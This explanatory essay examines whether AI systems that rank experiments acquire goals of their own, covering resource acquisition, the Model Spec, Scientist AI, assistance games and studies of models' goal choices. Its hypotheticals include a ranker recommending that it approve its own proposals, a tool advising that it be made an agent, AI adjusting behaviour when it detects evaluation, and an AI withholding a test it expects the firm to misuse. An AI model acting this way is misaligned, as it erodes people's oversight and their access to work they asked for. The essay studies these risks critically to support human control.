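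The distinction is harder to draw when a capability has many uses. Suppose the laboratory can buy a general-purpose instrument for 25 instead of making the three specialised builds for 15. The specialised builds are cheaper by 10 for the present question. But if a second question would require another 15 of specialised builds, the general instrument has the lower expected cost when the chance of a second question is above two thirds. The choice then depends on what the laboratory will want to know later. A ranker infers a goal if it estimates this from the laboratory's past projects, but constructs one if it simply assumes that more questions are better.

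Almost any research programme that lasts long enough would favour the general instrument, more data, more computing time and wider access to records. A reviewer who sees a ranker recommend these therefore learns little about which goal they serve, and this is part of the argument that tools tend to become agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, makes the same distinction as the example. It forbids models from accumulating resources as an end in itself but lets them consider resources where this is strictly instrumental to following instructions. The rule is clear, but a purchase made for either reason can look the same until the question changes or someone cancels the project.

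A long plan is also hard for a person to check. Its first steps may produce no results for a reviewer to judge them by. Each experiment with an uncertain result adds branches, so a plan for ten experiments with two possible results each can specify up to 1,023 choices of what to do next. A chain of builds is easier to review because each build should have only one outcome.

### How well AI chooses experiments for a task people have set

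These difficulties would matter less if AI systems chose experiments too poorly for anyone to rely on their plans. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability in AI research. They wrote eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and fixed how each would be scored. The system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one processor. Twenty-four experienced researchers, at least two per task, attempted the tasks with the same programming agent and limits.

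The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the computing time. This figure is uncertain because there were so few tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Among leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

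This is strong evidence that an AI can choose experiments well for a goal it did not set, but weaker evidence about long plans, because every task had a fast, reliable score and equipment that was ready to use. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, lacked this foresight and rarely repeated an experiment to check. Measuring the variation makes every later result easier to interpret, even though it does not improve the score.

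Longer deliberation may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. It often began to predict results and list the conditions under which it would abandon a run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, though the uncertainty range includes no gain.

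The researchers also hid the scoring method in four of the tasks and told the models only that a score existed. In almost every run, the two models tested built their own evaluation sets to measure progress. This was a subgoal of the task people had set, and nobody had asked for it. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its measurements often predicted the real score poorly. Efficiency roughly halved for both models, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts in the comparison had seen the scoring method, so the models may have done better against experts who had not.

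None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, which also mostly combined known methods. The models did not need original ideas to compete with people on these tasks.

TasteVal does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals from language models with papers that scientists later published in the same fields. The models fell well short of the human communities. The gap was smaller in finding the directions that scientists pursued than in turning them into concrete approaches. Matching what scientists publish is an imperfect test, because a proposal that nobody pursued could still be good. But the contrast supports leaving the choice of problem to people and the choice of experiments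 to the AI, at least where the results are quick to score.

### Letting an AI plan without giving it a free hand

People could list the capabilities worth building and leave the AI to rank everything else. This keeps purchases under human control, but if the laboratory lists only the exact probe, a ranker with a lookahead of two still assigns no value to the first build. If the laboratory gives a bonus for every build, the ranker may make unnecessary builds. In Hassoon and Dredze's tests, a version of CG-Plan that left out the direct route made two builds where a direct measurement would have been enough, which raised its average cost from 4.1 to 9.2.

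A list of what each build makes possible works better than a list of what each is worth. Technicians often know what a build makes possible, and experience can correct their mistakes. The ranker can then work out each build's value from the research question. But people will leave out capabilities they have not thought of, and those may be where an AI could help most.

The AI could instead propose whole plans for approval. A person reviewing the example could then judge whether the weak probe is right at least about 65 per cent of the time, instead of checking all 136 probes. Building is cheaper unless the probe is that accurate, and someone who has used it can probably say whether it is. The proposal should therefore state the question, the builds the plan needs, the cost of the best route without them, and what would make the plan pointless.

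OpenAI's 2025 document describes a similar arrangement for long tasks in general. The user and the model agree on which subgoals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The agreement expires at a set time, and the model then stops until someone renews the agreement. The document also warns that asking for confirmation of trivial actions can train people to approve everything. Approving one plan with three builds reduces that risk, provided the AI asks again before it adds a fourth.

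OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes a new section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown, but regrets that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects. A laboratory that wants firm limits on what its AI acquires is better off writing them into each agreement.

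The third possibility is to let the AI plan freely within a budget. This takes the least of people's time, and it suits plans that consist mostly of cheap measurements. It works badly if nobody compares the budget with the full cost of the plan. In the example, an AI with a budget of 15 could complete all three builds and then be unable to afford the probe. The AI's own cost estimate may also be too low. In the circuit tests, CG-Plan's initial estimate was 6.1, about two thirds of what it went on to spend, because the formula assumes the best outcome for every experiment.

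A budget also limits how much the AI spends but not what it acquires. In one of Hassoon and Dredze's tests, a ranker that sometimes acted at random made 24 builds, mostly decoys, for less than a quarter of its budget. A useless measurement wastes money, but an instrument or a set of passwords remains available for other purposes. A laboratory could therefore let the AI spend freely on measurements up to a cap and require approval for anything that will still be usable after the question is answered. Access to data can expire at that point, and the laboratory's staff can keep control of the equipment.

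## Whether ranking for someone else's goals gives the AI goals of its own

If a ranker recommends an instrument that would help with almost any project, a reviewer cannot tell from the purchase whose goal it serves. There is also an argument that any good ranker must have goals of its own, whatever it recommends. It has four steps:

1. Putting every experiment in order requires a utility.
2. People cannot supply all of that utility.
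3. The ranker therefore has to fill in what is missing.
4. A system that fills in part of a utility and ranks by it has a goal of its own.

If the argument is sound, it applies even to a ranker that people built only to give advice.

### Testing each step

A complete ranking needs a utility function, because Blackwell's theorem leaves most pairs of experiments unordered and information gain orders them regardless of how much each answer matters.

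A principal can often manage without a complete ranking, though. Without a value for L, the ranker can still correctly report that, at the prices used earlier, the durability test goes first if L is below 32 and the toxicity test goes first if L is above 32. For a committee, the ranker can produce one list for each member's utility and mark the experiments near the top of every list. People who can't state everything they care about therefore only have to state enough to settle the current choice.

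The ranker has to fill a gap itself only if a decision can't wait for a person to fill it. This is common in a laboratory that starts 1,000 experiments a day. Even there, the ranker could toss a coin between experiments it cannot order. If L is between 20 and 60, a coin toss between the two tests costs the firm at most 0.7 million on average. Always running the toxicity test costs at most 0.6 million, which is slightly better, but somebody has to decide to compare the options by their worst case.

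Whether filling the gap amounts to having a goal depends on what the ranker fills it with. An estimate that the firm would pay 60 million to avoid a toxic battery is a belief about the firm, and even someone who wished the firm ill could hold it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly argues that a system can predict whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle. LawZero is the non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.

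In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. For example, a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, has no goal in this sense if its training only rewards it for matching the data, but it does if it artificially counts one class double. By the same standard, a ranker that puts L at 60 because the firm's records point to 60 has a belief, and it shows a preference if it then doubles the figure because toxicity seems especially bad.

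If the principal has no settled view on a figure, a ranker that picks one constructs part of the utility, but that is far from having a goal it would defend. The analysts who assumed that trial results stay useful for ten years also shaped SWOG's rankings, and that doesn't suggest they had their own goals for cancer research.

The argument is persuasive largely because the word "goal" is ambiguous. It can mean a number in a calculation, which the principal can read and overwrite, or a lasting preference that a system acts to protect. People who worry about AI with goals mostly mean the lasting preference. The four steps show only that the ranker may supply some of the numbers.

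### Reversing the payoffs

One way to look for a lasting preference is to reverse the utility and see whether the ranking changes to match. Bengio and colleagues describe holding a goal as a choice between that goal and its negation, so a ranker with no goal of its own should rank experiments equally well for either.

Suppose both battery tests are free, L is 100, and the firm can seal the toxic part in a steel case. The durability test is then worth 6.5 million and the toxicity test 4.5 million. If we reverse the sign of every payoff, the ranker is working for someone who gains whatever the firm loses. The durability test is worth 4.0 million to this person and the toxicity test 5.4 million, so the order should change. A ranker that kept the durability test first, or lowered its estimate of the toxicity test's accuracy, would have failed.

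Without the steel case, this check is uninformative, because reversing every payoff doesn't change the value of any test when the only actions are to build or stay out. A test's value then depends on how far its results can push the payoff from building past the break-even point, and the reversal doesn't change those distances. An evaluator would have to check what the ranker recommends after each result, since every recommendation should switch.

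A finer check is to vary one payoff at a time. At the earlier prices, the order of the two tests should change at L = 32. If the ranker has added an undisclosed 20 million to L on behalf of the workers who dismantle old batteries, its order will change at a stated L of 12. The evaluator can measure the addition from this shift without knowing how the ranker works.

A ranker can fail the check without having a goal of its own. Its designers might have prohibited it from helping someone who profits from toxic batteries, and in refusing, it would enforce a constraint that people chose. The principal can see this if the ranker refuses openly, but not if it slants the ranking instead.

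Passing is not conclusive either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect evaluation and adjust their behaviour. The reversal would also fail to reveal some preferences. A ranker that favoured buying more equipment could recommend it to both sides and still rank the two tests correctly each time. To find that preference, the evaluator would have to compare the ranker's plan with the cheapest plan that answers the same question.

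### Reporting probabilities and leaving values to others

Philosophers disagreed in the 1950s about whether human scientists could keep values out of their work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they could not. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require much more evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

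Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey added that no single standard of acceptance could be right, because people use the same hypothesis in many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some decisions than in others. A 2 per cent chance that the battery material is toxic might be acceptable in a satellite but not in a toy.

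Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This objection seems weak if the scientist is only stating a degree of belief, since people can be 70 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their confidence. The philosopher Heather Douglas later extended Rudner's argument in a way that is harder to answer. Long before scientists have a probability to report, they make uncertain choices, such as whether an ambiguous tissue sample shows a tumour, and mistakes in these choices also have bad consequences.

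Isaac Levi accepted that scientists adopt hypotheses but held that the search for truth has its own standards of evidence, so practical consequences need not determine how much evidence is required. The philosopher Robert Audi, discussing the exchange between Rudner and Levi, notes that if good scientific method requires moral judgments, people can't treat it as a neutral way to decide between competing moral views. A funder that uses a ranker to settle a dispute between groups of patients has the same problem.

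Jeffrey's division of labour suits a ranker well. The AI can report how likely each result is in each state of the world, and the principal can supply the payoffs. But Douglas's point also applies, because a program has to leave some possibilities out. If it ignores anything with a probability below 1 per cent, and the chance of toxicity is 0.8 per cent, it will value the toxicity test at zero. The test is worth 0.8 million if L is 100 and almost 6 million if L is 1,000. The cutoff looks like a technical setting, but a safe value for it depends on L.

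This doesn't force the ranker to have values of its own, because the program could calculate the cutoff from the largest L the firm considers possible, or the firm could set the cutoff itself. But a division between facts and values does have to cover the steps inside the calculation as well as the final list.

### A predictor with no stake in the results

Scientist AI is close to a machine version of Jeffrey's proposal. In the 2025 version, the AI keeps a set of theories about the data, each with a probability, and a generator proposes experiments that would help tell the theories apart. The same AI is also used as a guardrail, which screens out proposals that are too likely to be dangerous or unethical. People run the experiments and add the results to the data.

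Bengio and colleagues describe how to train the generator without running real experiments. A program picks a candidate experiment, picks a theory in proportion to its probability, and simulates a result as if that theory were correct. It divides the probability of the result under that theory by the result's average probability under all the theories. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over many simulations, is the information gain. If two equally likely theories predict opposite results, the ratio is always 2 and the experiment yields 1 bit, whereas it yields nothing if they predict the same result. The generator does not always propose the highest-scoring experiment, so scientists see a varied selection.

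People's values enter this design through the list of harms, the level of risk the guardrail allows, and the choice to rank experiments by bits of information, but the design does not refer to a user's payoffs.

A later overview from LawZero, *The Scientist AI*, seems to rule out even this much direction. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average over both instead of looking for an experiment to distinguish them. It has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and a user has no way to give it one.

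Such a system can still be used to rank experiments, because a ranking needs only predictions from the AI, and a separate program can do the rest. For the battery firm, the program would request the probabilities that the material is durable, that it is toxic, that the cheap screen flags a toxic sample, and that it flags a safe one. The program would then combine these probabilities with payoffs the firm has written down. The AI would never receive the payoffs, and its predictions should not depend on them.

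The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues allows for such a program. It places any agency the system needs in "scaffolding", ordinary code around the predictor that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside description of the design, also says that the scaffold receives the assigned goal, makes the plan and proposes actions. The user can therefore give a goal to the whole system but not to the predictor itself. This works well for a ranker because anyone checking the result can read the payoffs in the code.

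A ranker may not be able to ask every question it needs to. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest preventing users of a public version from asking about agents' behaviour, to avoid misuse. A ranker could then not ask what the firm would do after a pass, or what the firm's past spending implies about L, so the firm would have to state both.

The guardrail can also leave some experiments in a ranking without a score. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would cause one of the listed harms, so the system gives no answer. An experiment that depended on the answer would have no score. The ranker should mark that experiment as withheld, because leaving it out would make it look worthless.

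The main safety claim concerns the predictor's training, which never rewards it for what happens after someone uses an answer. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden aims. The result does not cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or agents that people build around the predictor. It also depends on separating facts from claims in the training data, and the paper gives only a list of requirements for doing so.

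Whether the complete system is an agent depends on who runs the experiments. The 2025 paper notes that one could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next query. A robot laboratory would do this if it automatically ran the top-ranked experiment and returned the result. The predictor would be the same, but no person would decide whether to act on its ranking.

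### Whether tools turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could remain a tool. In his account, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score highest, but a tool only shows the result, while an agent takes the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. A ranker that prints a list is a tool in this sense, and it would be a mistake to say that it wants something.

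Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes this view and argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly because some data are much more informative than others, so a system that chooses its own data learns faster. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within one part in 1,000 of the possible range. It needs on the order of 1,000 tests if it chooses temperatures at random, but only about ten if each test halves the remaining range.

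Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

These are good reasons to let an AI choose experiments, but they don't show that it needs its own utility. The halving method chooses each test based on the last result, but its whole aim comes from the person who wants to know the temperature. AlphaGo, another of Branwen's examples, first learned to predict human players' moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself, but people had decided that it should try to win.

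The economic part of the case is a more serious threat to human control. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. Branwen expects competition to push people out, and those who remain to check less carefully as they come to trust the system. This pressure varies by laboratory. Five minutes of review adds less than half a per cent to the length of a day-long experiment, but is impractical for each experiment in a laboratory that starts 1,000 experiments a day.

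Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI's own advice could create pressure to make it an agent. Suppose someone asks the AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be better at the job than any other. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan would not have to say this openly, since it could instead lead people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

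One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that keeps going. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest creating such an agent. In another comment, a reader asked when anyone understands a hypothetical system well enough to start thinking about how it might fail. Armstrong replied that it was easy to construct a simple case where a tool's best plan is to become an agent, and that the real question was how far such a case generalises. According to a further comment, future tools may well build on earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents.

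The danger depends partly on what the ranker is allowed to propose. A ranker that scores only the two battery tests cannot recommend giving itself more authority, but one that can also recommend changes to the laboratory may well do so. Suppose a person's approval costs 2,000 dollars per experiment and the laboratory plans 1,000 experiments. Letting the AI approve its own proposals would save 2 million dollars, whatever the experiments are for. Nobody has specified what the approvals are worth as a safeguard, so the ranker treats that value as zero.

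This recommendation comes from a correct calculation that leaves out the cost of reduced oversight, not from a desire for power. The laboratory could include that cost, but it would have to guess the amount, and a large enough saving would still outweigh it. A rule that the ranker may not propose changes to its own authority is safer, and the laboratory loses little by it because people can still consider such changes themselves.

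### Acting on an estimate of what someone wants

Assistance games, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have developed, take the opposite approach to Scientist AI by making the AI an agent whose goal is to satisfy a person's utility. Only the person knows that utility, so the AI learns about it from what the person says and does, and acts on its best estimate in the meantime.

An AI in this position can have a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose it can run the durability test for 3 million or do nothing, with the same probabilities for L as before. The test has a net value of 1.6 million if L is 20 (probability 0.2), 3.0 million if L is 60 (probability 0.4) and −3.0 million if L is 200 (probability 0.4). Running it without asking is worth 0.32 million on average. If the AI lets the firm refuse, and the firm refuses only when L is 200, the average rises to 1.52 million.

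The AI gains from the firm's veto because it is uncertain about L and expects the firm to use the veto well. If it were sure that L was 60, the veto would be worth nothing to it. If it expected the firm to refuse by mistake at L = 60 as well, asking would return the average to 0.32 million, no better than going ahead. An AI that is confident about what people want, or thinks they judge badly, therefore loses its reason to defer. It may also be confident and wrong, for example because it learned L from answers that depended on how it worded its questions.

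Such an AI has a goal, but that goal is defined by whatever the principal's utility turns out to be. It should pass the reversal test, since it would act differently if it had evidence that the firm had changed its mind. The concern is that it might do too much on the firm's behalf. In an earlier example, a ranker left out the durability test because it expected the firm to misuse the result. An AI in an assistance game could make the same decision and consider it helpful.

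### What language models choose when the goal is vague

Today's language models may have preferences that the ranking task does not, in principle, require.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. Nobody told the players which potions to pursue. A surprise test at the end measured how many recipes they had learned.

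People tended to explore first, then learn the recipes, then rehearse them. Most of the models behaved differently. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy potions and repeated potions more often than people did. They brewed more successfully than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they had mostly repeated what they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in its choices and learned nearly all the recipes. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as human participants, had only a limited effect on which goals they chose.

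Most of these models have newer successors, and a game about potions is very different from laboratory work. A bias towards easy successes would still be a problem in a ranker, because it would favour experiments whose results everyone can predict. Some of what Molinaro and colleagues found is hardly a preference, such as several models' tendency to choose the first potion listed. They also note that matching people is not always desirable. The study is better evidence that a model's choices aren't neutral when it isn't given a goal than that the model has a goal it would defend.

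De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave models a stated goal and still found large differences between their scores. They asked 11 open-weight models whether each of 142 short arguments about controversial topics was worth pursuing for each of 71 objectives, which were positions such as opposing collectivism. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, one argument was that a multi-party system makes it harder to reach a majority. When the objective was to oppose collectivism, three models gave this argument scores of at least 0.97, while all three Qwen models scored it at or near zero.

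The differences added up over a series of choices. In simulated 100-step interviews, every model faced the same kind of choices, and the program always picked the option the model scored highest. One model covered 23 topics on average and another covered 45, while random choice covered 33. A laboratory could therefore get a broad or a narrow research programme depending on which model it installed.

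It is unclear how much of this is preference. Models may disagree because they have different beliefs about what is relevant to a vague objective. When the objective matched the argument's original topic, all 11 models gave the argument high scores. More specific instructions also helped. When De Lima and Yang told the models that repeated information was less valuable, one model's average score for points similar to ones already confirmed fell from 0.82 to 0.26. Without that instruction, seeing the same history barely changed its scores. Smaller models often didn't adjust their scores even with the instruction.

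The models in this study had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, so they were far from the most capable available, and there was no later decision to judge their choices against. A laboratory could run a similar check on its own ranker by giving several models the same objective and comparing their lists. If the lists agree, the objective is probably clear enough, and the laboratory can use any differences to find out what it forgot to specify.

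### Predicting values and deciding on them

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that a future AI should not choose research questions for people, even if it had no preferences of its own and could predict perfectly what they value. They compare the choice to an election. Even a certain prediction of the winner could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They also hold that people partly form their values through deliberation, so skipping it could remove the process the AI is supposed to predict.

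This objection applies even if the AI's estimate of someone's utility is only a belief. An AI without any goals could in effect take over a decision if people simply adopted its predictions. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI collect people's preferences and propose research agendas. People would set the standards for judging those proposals, keep real authority to reject them, and give reasons for the ones they adopt.

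An obvious reply is that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, so an accurate AI might represent the public better. Heidari and Mohseni accept this possibility and want to use AI to make deliberation more inclusive. They also admit that human direction can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. Slowness is a serious drawback when people die because of delay, and they allow that extreme urgency may justify putting speed ahead of understanding.

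The comparison with an election is strongest for decisions that affect many people, such as how a country divides its research budget between common and rare diseases. It is weaker for a firm choosing between two tests, where a manager can read the AI's estimate that L is 60, agree with it and sign the order in a few minutes. But the workers who will dismantle the batteries have no part in that decision, and the manager's signature does not authorize the ranking on their behalf.
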